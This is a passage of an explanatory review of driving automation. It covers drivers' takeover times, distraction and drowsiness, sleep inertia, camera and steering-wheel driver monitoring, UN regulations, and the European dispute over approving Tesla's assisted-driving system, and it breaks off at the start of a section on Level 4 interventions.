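Suppose a driver travelling at 108 km/h is ten seconds from a stalled car. One driver touches the brake after two seconds, which switches off the automation, but keeps the same speed and only brakes properly after seven seconds. Another does nothing for five seconds and then brakes properly. The first driver's takeover time is three seconds shorter, but that driver has to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, while the second needs only 3 m/s².

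If the system switches off as soon as the first driver touches a control, nobody responds to the stalled car for the next five seconds. Louw and colleagues recommend that the car help with braking or steering while the driver takes over. A system that kept braking until the driver had clearly begun to act would protect people who take over quickly but aren't ready to drive.

Whether a warning makes drivers start the right manoeuvre earlier, while there is still room for it, is a better test than takeover time. Takeover time measures the driver's first input, which may not be the start of that manoeuvre. A display that gets hands on the wheel half a second sooner may make no difference to safety if the driver then spends that half second working out what is wrong. Experiments should therefore record takeover time, the time when the right manoeuvre starts, and how urgent the situation was when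 the driver acted.

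## Other tasks, drowsiness and sleep before a takeover

How quickly drivers take over depends partly on what they were doing before the request. Someone who is texting has to look up, put down the phone, stop thinking about the message and accept leaving it unfinished. A driver with nothing to do may instead become drowsy or fall asleep.

### Four ways a task can delay a takeover

A non-driving task can keep drivers' eyes off the road, occupy their hands or minds, or make them reluctant to stop the task. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found the longest takeover delay when drivers used a handheld device, which added 1.33 seconds on average, or 40 metres of travel at 108 km/h. A visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds compared with no task. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers without a task, but this figure comes from five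 or fewer studies.

It makes sense that drivers take longer to respond when their hands are full than when they are only glancing at a screen. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request, especially when their arms had farther to move. The drivers in Zeeb and colleagues' study had nothing to put down, so they avoided most of this delay.

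The 1.33-second figure may overstate the delay in an emergency. In Zhang and colleagues' mixed model, holding a device multiplies takeover time by e^0.231, or 1.26. This would lengthen an urgent takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, an increase of 0.56 seconds. When urgency is low, it would add about 0.9 seconds.

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) combined only Level 3 experiments and expressed the delays in standard deviations. Drivers with any active task took back control 0.66 standard deviations later than drivers who were monitoring the road. The table compares the separate effects with Zhang and colleagues' results.

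| What delays the driver | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and Bengler |
|---|---|---|
| Hands full | +1.33 s | 0.63 standard deviations |
| Eyes on a visual task | +0.29 s | 0.33 standard deviations |
| Mind occupied | No clear effect | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Reluctance to stop | Not measured | Not measured |

Both analyses put full hands well ahead of a visual task. They probably share some experiments, though, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

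Shi and Bengler expected drivers to switch faster from a task that uses the same kinds of thinking as driving. Tetris, like driving, requires people to judge positions and match their actions to what they see, whereas listening to music does not. Drivers did take over later after dissimilar tasks, but the effect of 0.10 is half the size that researchers usually call small. A driver who is listening to music can also watch the road, which probably matters more than how similar the task is to driving.

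Mental tasks can still lower drivers' situation awareness, meaning what they know about the traffic. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites experiments in which talking to a passenger, making phone calls and using a smartphone had this effect.

The evidence that drivers are reluctant to stop a task is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over with a large time budget than with a small one. Some of that extra time may reflect reluctance, and some may be sensible preparation. To separate the two, researchers could give two groups the same game and let only one group save its progress. If the group that couldn't save took over later, the game's demands on the eyes, hands and mental load could not explain the delay, because they would be the same for both groups.

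### Switching from the news to the road

A more recent experiment shows that everyday tasks are hard to rank. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers take over six times each in a simulator, three times on a motorway and three in a city. Before each request, the drivers listened to music, watched a video, or read news and summarised it aloud.

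Liu and colleagues conclude that the news task caused the longest delays. It did on the motorway, but in the city drivers took slightly longer after the video. The comparison between music and news also has only 12 valid participants. Its effect size is 0.501, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences, which gives a test statistic of:

t = 0.501 × √12 = 1.74

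With 12 people, a difference needs a t value of about 2.20 to reach the usual 5% threshold. The difference between summarising the news and listening to music is below that, so chance could explain it. The difference between city and motorway has a t value of 2.37. The experiment therefore supports the claim that takeovers take longer in the city more strongly than the claim that summarising the news is worse than listening to music.

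In interviews, the drivers consistently called the news task the most distracting and said the music hardly disturbed them.

### Tasks that affect control more than timing

Takeover time alone can understate the risk of a hands-free phone call. Zhang and colleagues found no clear delay from auditory or mentally demanding tasks, but a driver on a call can brake as soon as the tone sounds without knowing that a van is coming up behind. Zhang and colleagues also cite several studies in which drivers under high mental load or time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

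Mole and colleagues' letter-counting task is a small example from Level 2, since it barely delayed drivers but weakened their steering corrections.

Conversely, a driver who takes an extra second to put down a book may then drive as well as anyone else, if the time budget was long enough. In Louw and colleagues' fog experiment, a later takeover did not mean a later start to the avoidance manoeuvre. Banning handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would therefore make takeovers faster but might not improve the driving that follows.

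### Why doing little makes drivers sleepy

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* separates three kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from working too hard, passive fatigue from having too little to do, and sleep-related fatigue from too little sleep or the time of day. Automation mainly adds passive fatigue, because it takes over the constant small corrections that give a manual driver some stimulation even on a dull road.

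Automation may also reveal tiredness that was already there. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes an experiment in which people who kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier with an automated car than when driving by hand, fell asleep involuntarily more often, and had slower reactions and more lapses of attention. According to NASA, a study at its Ames Research Center suggests that people short of sleep are especially susceptible to this.

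In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl and colleagues tried to distinguish boredom from lack of sleep. They tracked the fatigue of 60 drivers in a simulator for an hour, in five-minute steps. According to UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, the drivers were in four groups of 15. Two groups were short of sleep and two had slept normally, and in each pair one group drove by hand while the other used automation. According to Wörle and Metz's summary in *Misuse or abuse of automation*, drivers with automation became fatigued faster and reached higher levels.

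In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) had people sit through 50 minutes of Level 3 driving with no other task. Of these drivers, 80% showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

Researchers often measure sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting to stay awake). The scale is quick, but being asked for a rating may rouse a drowsy driver. A camera can instead measure PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed or nearly closed, usually defined as covering at least 80% of the pupil. This doesn't interrupt the drive, but it can miss a driver who is bored and inattentive with open eyes.

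### What the reviews say about drowsy takeovers

In a 2022 review of 58 articles, Merlhiot and Bueno found that both distraction and drowsiness lengthened takeover times. They were less certain about takeover quality, because many studies hadn't measured it and most had tested only mildly drowsy drivers.

Pan, Logan and colleagues updated the earlier review's section on drowsiness in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*. They added 12 articles published between March 2021 and October 2024 to 17 of its articles, so the two reviews overlap a lot. In the update, drowsiness tended to increase with the length of the automated drive and the level of automation.

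The update also found that non-driving tasks made drivers less drowsy, but these drivers then braked later, accelerated or braked harder, and came closer to a collision. Younger drivers became drowsy more easily, yet older drivers performed worse in takeovers, steering later and crashing more often. Drowsiness can't be the only explanation for poor takeovers if the more alert group does worse. The result for older drivers differs from Zhang and colleagues' finding that age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

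Experimental results are mixed on whether fatigue affects takeovers at all. Wörle and Metz cite two experiments in which fatigue or sleepiness worsened takeovers and one in which fatigue made no difference. Some of the null results may be because the drivers were only mildly drowsy and could probably still make an effort when an alarm sounded.

Findings on physiological measures also conflict. Pan and colleagues give a lower heart rate as an example of reduced drowsiness, but Coyne and colleagues found that heart rate fell as drivers became fatigued. A low heart rate could therefore indicate either calm or sleepiness.

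### Can a moderate task keep drivers ready?

If boredom makes drivers sleepy, an undemanding task might do more good than harm. Coyne and colleagues' results partly support this, because their drivers were more fatigued after the 50-minute automated drive without a task than while doing an n-back memory task. But fatigue also builds up with time, so the comparison is convincing only if both drives were equally long.

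Pan and colleagues' review suggests that other tasks help drivers stay awake but make them less ready to take over. This may depend on the length of the drive. After ten minutes, a driver with a tablet has little drowsiness to prevent and still has to put the tablet down. After an hour, the same driver might take over faster than one who has been struggling to stay awake. A fair test would compare takeovers after long drives with and without a task, and measure their quality as well as their time.

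The choice of task matters because some tasks use neither the hands nor the eyes. Pan and colleagues report that voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving kept people more alert and helped them resume steering sooner. Giving drivers a road-monitoring task also led to faster braking and larger safety margins. These measures seem more promising than a game on a phone, although a driver who has to watch the road loses much of the benefit of Level 3.

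Allowing drivers to do other tasks isn't enough to keep all of them awake. Wörle and Metz discovered this by accident when they had 30 people use a Level 3 system in a simulator for six drives of 30 to 90 minutes each. About half of the drivers slept, even though they could do other things and had to stay alert enough to take over.

The researchers had made sleep likely by making two of the drives dull and starting one of them at six in the morning, after the drivers had slept for no more than four hours. People may also feel safer sleeping in a simulator, but Wörle and Metz cite an early test-track experiment in which 8 of 30 drivers fell asleep.

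Clearer instructions might not have helped much, because most participants who said they would sleep in a real Level 3 car knew that they weren't allowed to. They also trusted the system more than the other participants did, had more takeovers after sleep during the experiment, and made fewer errors in them. Perhaps they were willing to sleep because it had gone well, in which case each time drivers slept without problems would make them more willing to do it again.

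### Waking up to a takeover request

Sleep inertia is grogginess and poor performance after waking. It can last up to 30 minutes, though most of it usually passes sooner. Its severity depends partly on the sleep stage a person wakes from, which researchers identify by recording the brain's electrical activity. N1 is the lightest stage, N2 is stable sleep and N3 is deep sleep. Rapid eye movement sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams, usually comes later in the cycle.

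*Resync* (2021) reports that 60 seconds appeared to be enough for a takeover in Wörle and colleagues' first experiments on waking drivers, although reactions were about three seconds slower after sleep. Results were worse with a shorter warning. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) woke 31 simulator drivers from stable sleep and tested them 15 seconds later. The drivers made more errors than when alert. They kept their lane very badly for the first three minutes, and their speed was less steady for at least ten.

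At 108 km/h, a car travels 5.4 km in three minutes. Drivers slowed down after waking, which probably helped. Wörle, Metz and colleagues found in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior* that lane keeping recovered quickly after a nap but did not recover in drivers who stayed sleepy. The sleepy drivers also didn't slow down to compensate. A nap might therefore make the rest of the journey safer if the driver doesn't take over straight after it.

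Wörle and Metz cite an experiment by Hirsch and colleagues in which short naps did not affect takeovers or driving. This may be because light sleep leaves less sleep inertia than stable sleep.

*Strategic naps in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether limiting the length of a nap would avoid the problem. Airlines can use a similar approach, limiting pilots' naps to 40 minutes so that pilots don't reach deep sleep. In the simulator, 24 drivers had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep before a takeover request. Longer naps led to slower takeovers but not to more errors. Drivers made more errors when they woke from stable or deep sleep.

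A timer can't measure which sleep stage a driver has reached. The participants had slept for only about four hours the night before, so many were probably in stable sleep soon after they dozed off. Evidence on deep sleep (N3) is limited. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) report only 3 awakenings from N3, compared with 34 from N2 and 10 from N1. In another 20 drives, the participant was already awake when the takeover request came.

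The drivers had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel, and took 16.4 seconds on average. They may have spent some of this time waiting for the seat to rise from a reclined position. In the first 30 seconds after the takeover, their heart rate was about 9.5 beats per minute higher if they had woken from N2 or N3 than if they had already been awake. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that stress caused the increase. After waking, though, the drivers' brain activity still had features of sleep and they reported feeling sleepier, so a faster heart rate after waking doesn't mean that a driver is alert.

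People take much longer to take over when they have no deadline. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) ran 33 simulator drives with nine people, who took over in their own time after an alarm. After a nap, they took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most.

| Experiment | Time given after waking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wörle and colleagues | 15 s | More errors, and very poor lane keeping for 3 minutes |
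| Tomzig and colleagues | 30 s | Average takeover in 16.4 s, with more errors after stable or deep sleep |
| Diederichs and colleagues | No limit | Average takeover in 1.5 minutes |

These times measure different things. A person may be able to press a button within 20 seconds, prefer to wait a minute or two, and need several minutes to drive normally. A designer who used only the shortest time would give control to someone who can respond but can't yet drive well.

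### Why sleep fits Level 4 but not Level 3

A Level 3 system depends on the driver to respond to a takeover request, but United Nations rules allow it to begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the request. The average driver in Tomzig and colleagues' experiment took longer than that to respond.

A sleeping driver who responds in time could be more dangerous than one who doesn't respond. If the driver wakes after eight seconds and grabs the wheel, the system accepts this as a response and hands over control, even though the driver may be in the worst part of sleep inertia. The ten-second rule doesn't protect against this because it applies only when the driver fails to respond.

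At Level 4, the system can reach a safe stop without the driver, so a sleeping driver never has to handle an emergency. The system can also wake the driver well before the end of its operational design domain and keep driving while the grogginess wears off. If the car allowed ten minutes for this at 108 km/h, it would have to wake the driver 18 km before the motorway exit.

*The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving and User Preferences* (2026) surveyed 280 people, about 42% of whom intended to sleep during automated drives. Those who wanted the car to wake them before the automation ended asked for 7.7 minutes' notice on average, but at least half wanted five minutes or less. Five minutes would cover the period of worst lane keeping in Wörle and colleagues' experiment, but drivers there still had trouble holding a steady speed after ten minutes. A Level 4 car that lets people sleep may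 therefore have to wake them earlier than they would like, or stop somewhere safe until they are ready to drive.

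## How cars monitor the driver and enforce attention

A driver monitoring system uses steering-wheel sensors or a camera to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns drivers who seem distracted or sleepy. At Level 2, it checks whether drivers are supervising the car. Monitoring is harder at Level 3, because drivers are allowed to look away and the system has to estimate whether they could still take over.

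### From camera to warning

A Level 2 car may monitor the driver with a camera behind the steering wheel. Software estimates where the driver's eyes are pointing, then works out which area they are looking at, such as the road, a mirror or a phone. If it can't find the eyes, it may use the direction of the head instead, but this is a weak substitute because people can look down at a phone while barely moving their heads.

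An attention rule uses these glances to determine, for example, whether the driver has looked away for too long. If so, the car warns the driver, often with a symbol first and a sound or vibration later. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may slow to a stop, switch off its assistance or prevent the driver from switching it on again for a while.

A controlled stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill, while a lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to the next warning. A lockout also makes someone who has just ignored several warnings drive manually, which may help because manual driving forces people to look at the road.

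### What hands and eyes reveal

Many Level 2 cars check only the driver's hands. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for Britain's Department for Transport, describe the hands-off rule in United Nations Regulation 79, which covers steering assistance. These are the longest delays it allows:

| Time without hands on the wheel | What the system does | Distance at 108 km/h |
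|---|---|---|
| 15 s | Shows a visual warning | 450 m |
| 30 s | Adds a sound | 900 m |
| 60 s | Switches off the steering assistance | 1,800 m |

Under the rule on hands-off warnings, the first warning is due 15 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel. A driver who lets go and opens a book ten seconds before reaching a stalled car would therefore get no warning in time. Some systems warn after only five seconds. In the United States, where this rule doesn't apply, Carsten and colleagues report delays of up to 70 seconds.

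Most systems that check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel measure the resistance the hands apply to the steering. A light grip on a straight road produces little resistance, so these systems need time to detect that the driver has let go. Touch sensors in the wheel rim are faster. One manufacturer says its sensor can distinguish a full grip from the touch of a palm or finger in under half a second.

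Drivers can also easily fake resistance on the steering wheel. Some have pressed a leg against the wheel or attached an object such as a ball to it, and Carsten and colleagues note that an occasional nudge dismisses the warnings on most systems. Even when drivers are actually holding the wheel, this shows only that they could steer quickly, since they may have a phone in the other hand.

A camera detects some of what a hand sensor misses, but not everything:

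| Situation | Hand sensor | Gaze camera |
|---|---|---|
| One hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone | Attentive | Distracted |
| Hands in lap, eyes on the road | Inattentive | Attentive |
| Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | Attentive | Attentive |
| Sunglasses hide the eyes | Not affected | May have to rely on head direction |

Bright sunlight, poor calibration and a steering wheel that blocks the view can also defeat the camera. More cameras would help but cost more.

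The distraction in the third row is the hardest to detect. When people are deep in thought or on a demanding hands-free call, they tend to look more at the centre of the road and less at the edges of the scene. A system that counts looking ahead as attention would therefore rate a preoccupied driver as more attentive than one who is checking the mirrors. Carsten and colleagues conclude that the systems on sale in 2023 could not identify this kind of distraction in real time, and carmakers said the same in talks with the European Commission.

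### Working through an attention rule

Euro NCAP's limits are three seconds for a single glance away and ten seconds in total in any 30-second period. Carsten and colleagues report that Euro NCAP, whose ratings aren't law, planned to award points for inattention warnings from 2023 to encourage carmakers to fit them. European Union law made a distraction warning mandatory in new types of car from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026.

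AttenD, an algorithm for detecting distraction, uses a buffer instead of counting seconds in a time window. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills when the driver looks back. The car warns the driver when the buffer is empty. In a simple version, the buffer holds two seconds, and it drains and refills at the same rate.

Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for one second:

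| Time | Driver looks at | Total time away | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.5 s | Phone | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 1.5–2.5 s | Road | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| 2.5–4 s | Phone | 3 s | 0 s |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15–16 s | Phone | 10 s | 0 s |

The buffer runs out after four seconds, when a car at 108 km/h has travelled 120 metres. Under Euro NCAP's criteria, no single glance is long enough to count, and the total time spent looking away passes ten seconds only after 16 seconds, or 480 metres. If the stalled car was ten seconds away at the start, only the buffer would produce a warning in time.

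However, the buffer would also warn a driver who looks at the navigation screen once for two seconds. An employee of Smart Eye, which makes driver monitoring systems, told Carsten and colleagues, without citing a study, that truck drivers found a two-second limit annoying. Carsten and colleagues therefore prefer three seconds, while carmakers wanted a longer limit.

A driver who looks at a phone for one second in every three triggers neither rule, because the glances never total more than ten seconds in 30 and the buffer refills after each one.

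### Do warnings restore attention?

Warnings can make drivers look up, as reminders did in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, but some of those drivers still crashed into an object they were looking at. The sensor measures whether drivers look up, so a system could count even those who crashed as successes.

Carsten and colleagues describe a test-track study by Yang and colleagues (2021) in which people used Tesla's Autopilot with their hands off the wheel, although the system required hands on. The average takeover time didn't change, but the slow responses became slower. Long glances away from the road also delayed takeovers, and on three occasions the driver didn't respond to the takeover request.

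An American survey by Mueller and colleagues (2022) suggests that many owners have ignored a series of warnings at least once. Among users of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise, 44% said the car had locked them out of the system for not responding, as did 38% of Tesla Autopilot users. Some may have ignored the warnings to test what the car would do. The survey doesn't show whether these drivers paid more attention afterwards, as lockouts are meant to make them do.

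Drivers also learn what the sensor measures and adjust their behavior to it. In Merat and colleagues' simulator study, drivers soon learned to keep the automation on by looking ahead. A driver who nudges the wheel every 14 seconds never sees a warning under Regulation 79, and one who knows the three-second limit can look up after two and a half seconds. Designing a rule that prevents this is difficult because the car can enforce only what it can measure.

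False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose a camera assesses a driver 1,000 times, and the driver is distracted on 20 of those occasions. If it detects 90% of the distractions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 cases, it produces 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings are false, even though the camera classifies the driver correctly about 95% of the time. A driver could easily learn to silence them without thinking. Carsten and colleagues say it isn't known whether drivers will accept reprimands from a car when they feel they have attention to spare.

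### Predicting whether a driver can take over

A Level 3 system can't simply warn drivers who look away, so knowing how quickly they could respond would be more useful. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from data on the five seconds before a takeover request.

In one simulator study, 42 participants each took over control of the car four times at 100 km/h, after watching videos and answering questions about them or reading news and sending messages. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to measure pupil area and the average lengths of fixations and saccades. They combined these measurements into one score, which they interpret as related to situation awareness, and gave it to several machine-learning models along with other information. The best model, which combines many decision trees,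 predicted the category of reaction time with 81.8% accuracy.

The 81.8% accuracy comes from a test on only about 22 takeovers. The researchers could analyse 108 of the 168 takeovers, from 27 of the 42 people, after removing those with missing eye data, lost signals or abnormal responses. They set aside 20% of the 108 for the final test. An accuracy of 81.8% means 18 correct out of 22, and with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%.

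The test was probably also too easy. Wan and colleagues split the takeovers at random and don't mention keeping each driver's takeovers together. With a random split, almost every test takeover would come from a driver whose other takeovers had helped train the model. The model could then partly learn that certain drivers are slow, which wouldn't help it predict a new owner's takeovers.

A car has to monitor every driver, including those whose recordings a researcher would discard. If the model produced no result for the 36% of takeovers that the researchers removed and was correct for 81.8% of the rest, it would be correct for only 53% of all takeovers. Changing light on a real road would also disturb the pupil measurements.

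The model predicts reaction time, which ended when the driver pressed a "takeover" button. The drivers faced either an exit ramp or no event at all. As in Louw and colleagues' experiment, a driver who takes over quickly may not start the right manoeuvre early.

Reaction-time models like this one therefore aren't ready to be used to decide how many seconds a particular driver gets to take over. Researchers would first have to test them on new drivers in real cars, count lost recordings as failures, and predict when the driver starts the right manoeuvre. Simpler checks are more promising, such as detecting that the driver's eyes have been closed for a minute or that the seat is empty. These don't require predicting a reaction time, and either finding is a good reason to wake the driver or stop the car before an emergency arises.

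### The rules for Level 2 and Level 3

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems that the United Nations calls driver control assistance systems. These systems must check that drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both. They must also warn drivers who seem disengaged and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

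The regulation defines disengagement as the system's judgement that the driver can't currently perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. But it states that monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally disengaged. A car can therefore meet the rule without detecting a driver who is staring ahead and thinking about something else.

The regulation's original version includes two other requirements that matter for the dispute over Tesla. The car must not start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while it is warning the driver about disengagement. It also must not let the driver set a standard margin above the speed limit.

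The United Nations has been loosening parts of the regulation. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UN working party endorsed changes in January that would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. During these manoeuvres, drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to hold it elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs' meeting report, Norway welcomed the draft's stricter monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. A further proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let systems stop asking drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

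Norway's objection is serious. If the car decides when to overtake and the driver's hands are off the wheel, the driver's gaze is almost the only remaining sign of supervision, and it is a poor predictor of what the driver would do.

From July 2027, China's standard GB 44721-2026 is due to require Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. 蔺 reports that manufacturers must also tell users about the system's limits and when the user's role changes. Independent testers will check systems on tracks, on roads and in simulation. "Ability to take over" could mean anything from being awake in the driver's seat to being able to respond within a few seconds. The research supports checking that drivers are awake and in their seats far better than it supports predicting whether they can respond that quickly.

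At Level 3, monitoring could also detect that a driver is asleep before the car issues a takeover request, rather than during an emergency. The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157 serves a different purpose, which is to deal with drivers who fail to respond to a request.

### The dispute over Tesla's system in Europe

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that steers on motorways, country roads and city streets without requiring hands on the wheel. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. Other EU countries can each choose to recognise the approval, and nearly a dozen have, but EU-wide use requires a vote.

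Tesla's published safety case, *Article 39*, lists five exemptions the company requested from Regulation 171. Two would let the car start manoeuvres and not ask the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads, as long as the camera can monitor the driver. The other three concern cornering forces, speed, and starting manoeuvres even when the car has detected an inattentive driver or is giving a warning.

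Tesla argues that drivers supervise the system well. In North America, drivers received an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. That is still about 13 million lane changes. The figure also measures warnings rather than distraction itself, so a more lenient attention rule would lower it even if drivers were no more attentive.

Tesla also compared 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With the system on, about 92% of drivers made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before crossing the line, against 91% (moving left) and 81% (moving right) in manual driving. Looking at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen counted as a relevant check, so these figures include any drivers who looked only at the screen. The drivers were Tesla's own trained drivers, though Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results.

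On North American motorways, Tesla's camera detected fatigue a third as often per mile with the system on as in manual driving. This conflicts with the simulator experiments, in which automation generally made drivers sleepier. Warnings may have kept Tesla drivers alert, or drivers may have used the system and driven manually at different times of day.

The same uncertainty affects the crash figures. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer serious crashes with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. It acknowledges that these fleet comparisons don't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. If people switch the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets difficult, the comparisons will make the system look safer than it is.

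RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's figures alone. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of RDW's own testing and says that RDW's experts checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data. RDW also requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. Its argument depends heavily on driver monitoring. RDW first said that continuous, strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but later weakened the claim, saying the system was at least as safe.

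By the time of the later statement, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". In Tesla's North American data, crashes serious enough to set off an airbag occur about 0.2 times per million miles, a rate that would produce three in that distance. Having no such crashes would be mildly encouraging, but RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, and the cars may have covered some of the distance with the system off.

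In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argues that drivers supervise a system less well when it seems more capable, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. The studies of trust and Level 2 monitoring support this. ETSC also objects that a committee will decide in private whether to approve Tesla's system while American regulators are investigating it over traffic violations and its failure to warn drivers when its cameras can't see properly.

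In a letter to ministers, ETSC says independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Tesla's comparison with cars that have active safety features is directly relevant to this claim, but it is neither independent nor a controlled experiment.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos of sleeping drivers suggest that the monitoring can fail, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers it woke.

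RDW's response to the American evidence is that the two versions aren't comparable because their software differs. That is a fair point, but it also weakens Tesla's case, because most of the company's crash data come from North America. The European test data come mainly from Tesla's trained drivers, so neither set shows how well ordinary European owners supervise the European version, especially after months of use. RDW's monthly reports could provide some of this evidence if they included how often drivers looked away and how they responded to warnings.

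The Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against Tesla's system unless the company removed the setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit, according to GoAuto (2026). ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports that a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads. Finland has since recognised the approval.

Tesla has made some concessions by tightening the driver monitoring, renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cutting the maximum margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On 3 November, RDW approved a set of changes that included the lower margin, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The new name might reduce overtrust. Sweden's transport administration had asked Tesla to remove the margin altogether.

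EU countries are due to vote on 15 December on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, one of the most vocal sceptics, will now vote in favour. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one. France has also asked Tesla to monitor more closely how the system performs on French roads.

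## What remains for people to do at Level 4

At Level 4 nobody in the car has to take over for safety, so the stalled car 300 metres ahead is entirely the system's problem. If the system can't get past, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself. This describes the design, however, and a real system can fall short of it. People also still have several jobs around the edges of the automated drive:

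| Role | Where the person is | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming control at a planned exit | Driver's seat | Whether the trip continues without a stop |
| Intervening by choice | Driver's seat | Normally nothing, though a bad intervention can cause a crash |
| Supervising a test vehicle | Driver's seat | Safety, as at Level 2 |
| Remote assistance | Control centre | The advice the car acts on |
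| Remote driving | Control centre | Some or all of the driving, in real time |

Researchers have studied these roles much less than supervision at Level 2 or takeovers at Level 3. Vasta and Biondi averaged results from 41 articles on Level 2, and Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, but there is no similarly large set of simulator experiments on Level 4.

Some experiments labelled Level 4 also test a Level 3 task. In *Fully Automated Driving* (2016), Payre, Cestac and Delhomme had 69 people practise with a simulated car that needed no intervention, then measured how fast they resumed control in an emergency. Among drivers who had only simple practice, those with more trust reacted later. This is useful evidence about training, but a true Level 4 car would not have required them to take over in the emergency.

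### Leaving the motorway

Suppose a car drives itself only on motorways and its owner wants to leave at the next exit. The point where its domain ends is known in advance, so the system can give the owner several minutes' notice to take over. If the owner doesn't respond, the car stops before the exit.

The closest simulator evidence comes from a study by Diederichs and colleagues, in which nine participants took up to about 3.5 minutes to resume control after a nap. A car at 108 km/h travels 6.3 km in 3.5 minutes. Nine people are too few to show how long the slowest owners would take.

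People who are awake need less time. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, where drivers had no deadline for taking over, the slowest response took about 26 seconds. Drivers in Merat and colleagues' experiment needed up to 40 seconds to settle their steering. Together that is 66 seconds, or about 2 km at 108 km/h, so the car should ask the driver to take over at least 2 km before they need good control. They may need it well before the slip road. This estimate is rough because both experiments used practised drivers and neither tested a Level 4 exit.

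Long notice helps only if people use it. Some of Gomaa and colleagues' participants let the countdown run out before taking over, which at an exit would leave no time to settle into driving. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen tested a remedy in *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (2017). Their simulator drivers worked on a phone and, in some drives, heard an alert well before the request to take over. With the early alert, they looked at the road more before the handover and left the phone task sooner. They still had to take control immediately at the final request, so this too is Level 3 evidence, but early alerts should suit planned exits because the handover time is known in advance.

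Missed exits could still disrupt overall traffic. If 2,000 such cars used an exit every day and 1% of their drivers ignored the notice, 20 cars a day would stop near it.

### Intervening when nobody has to

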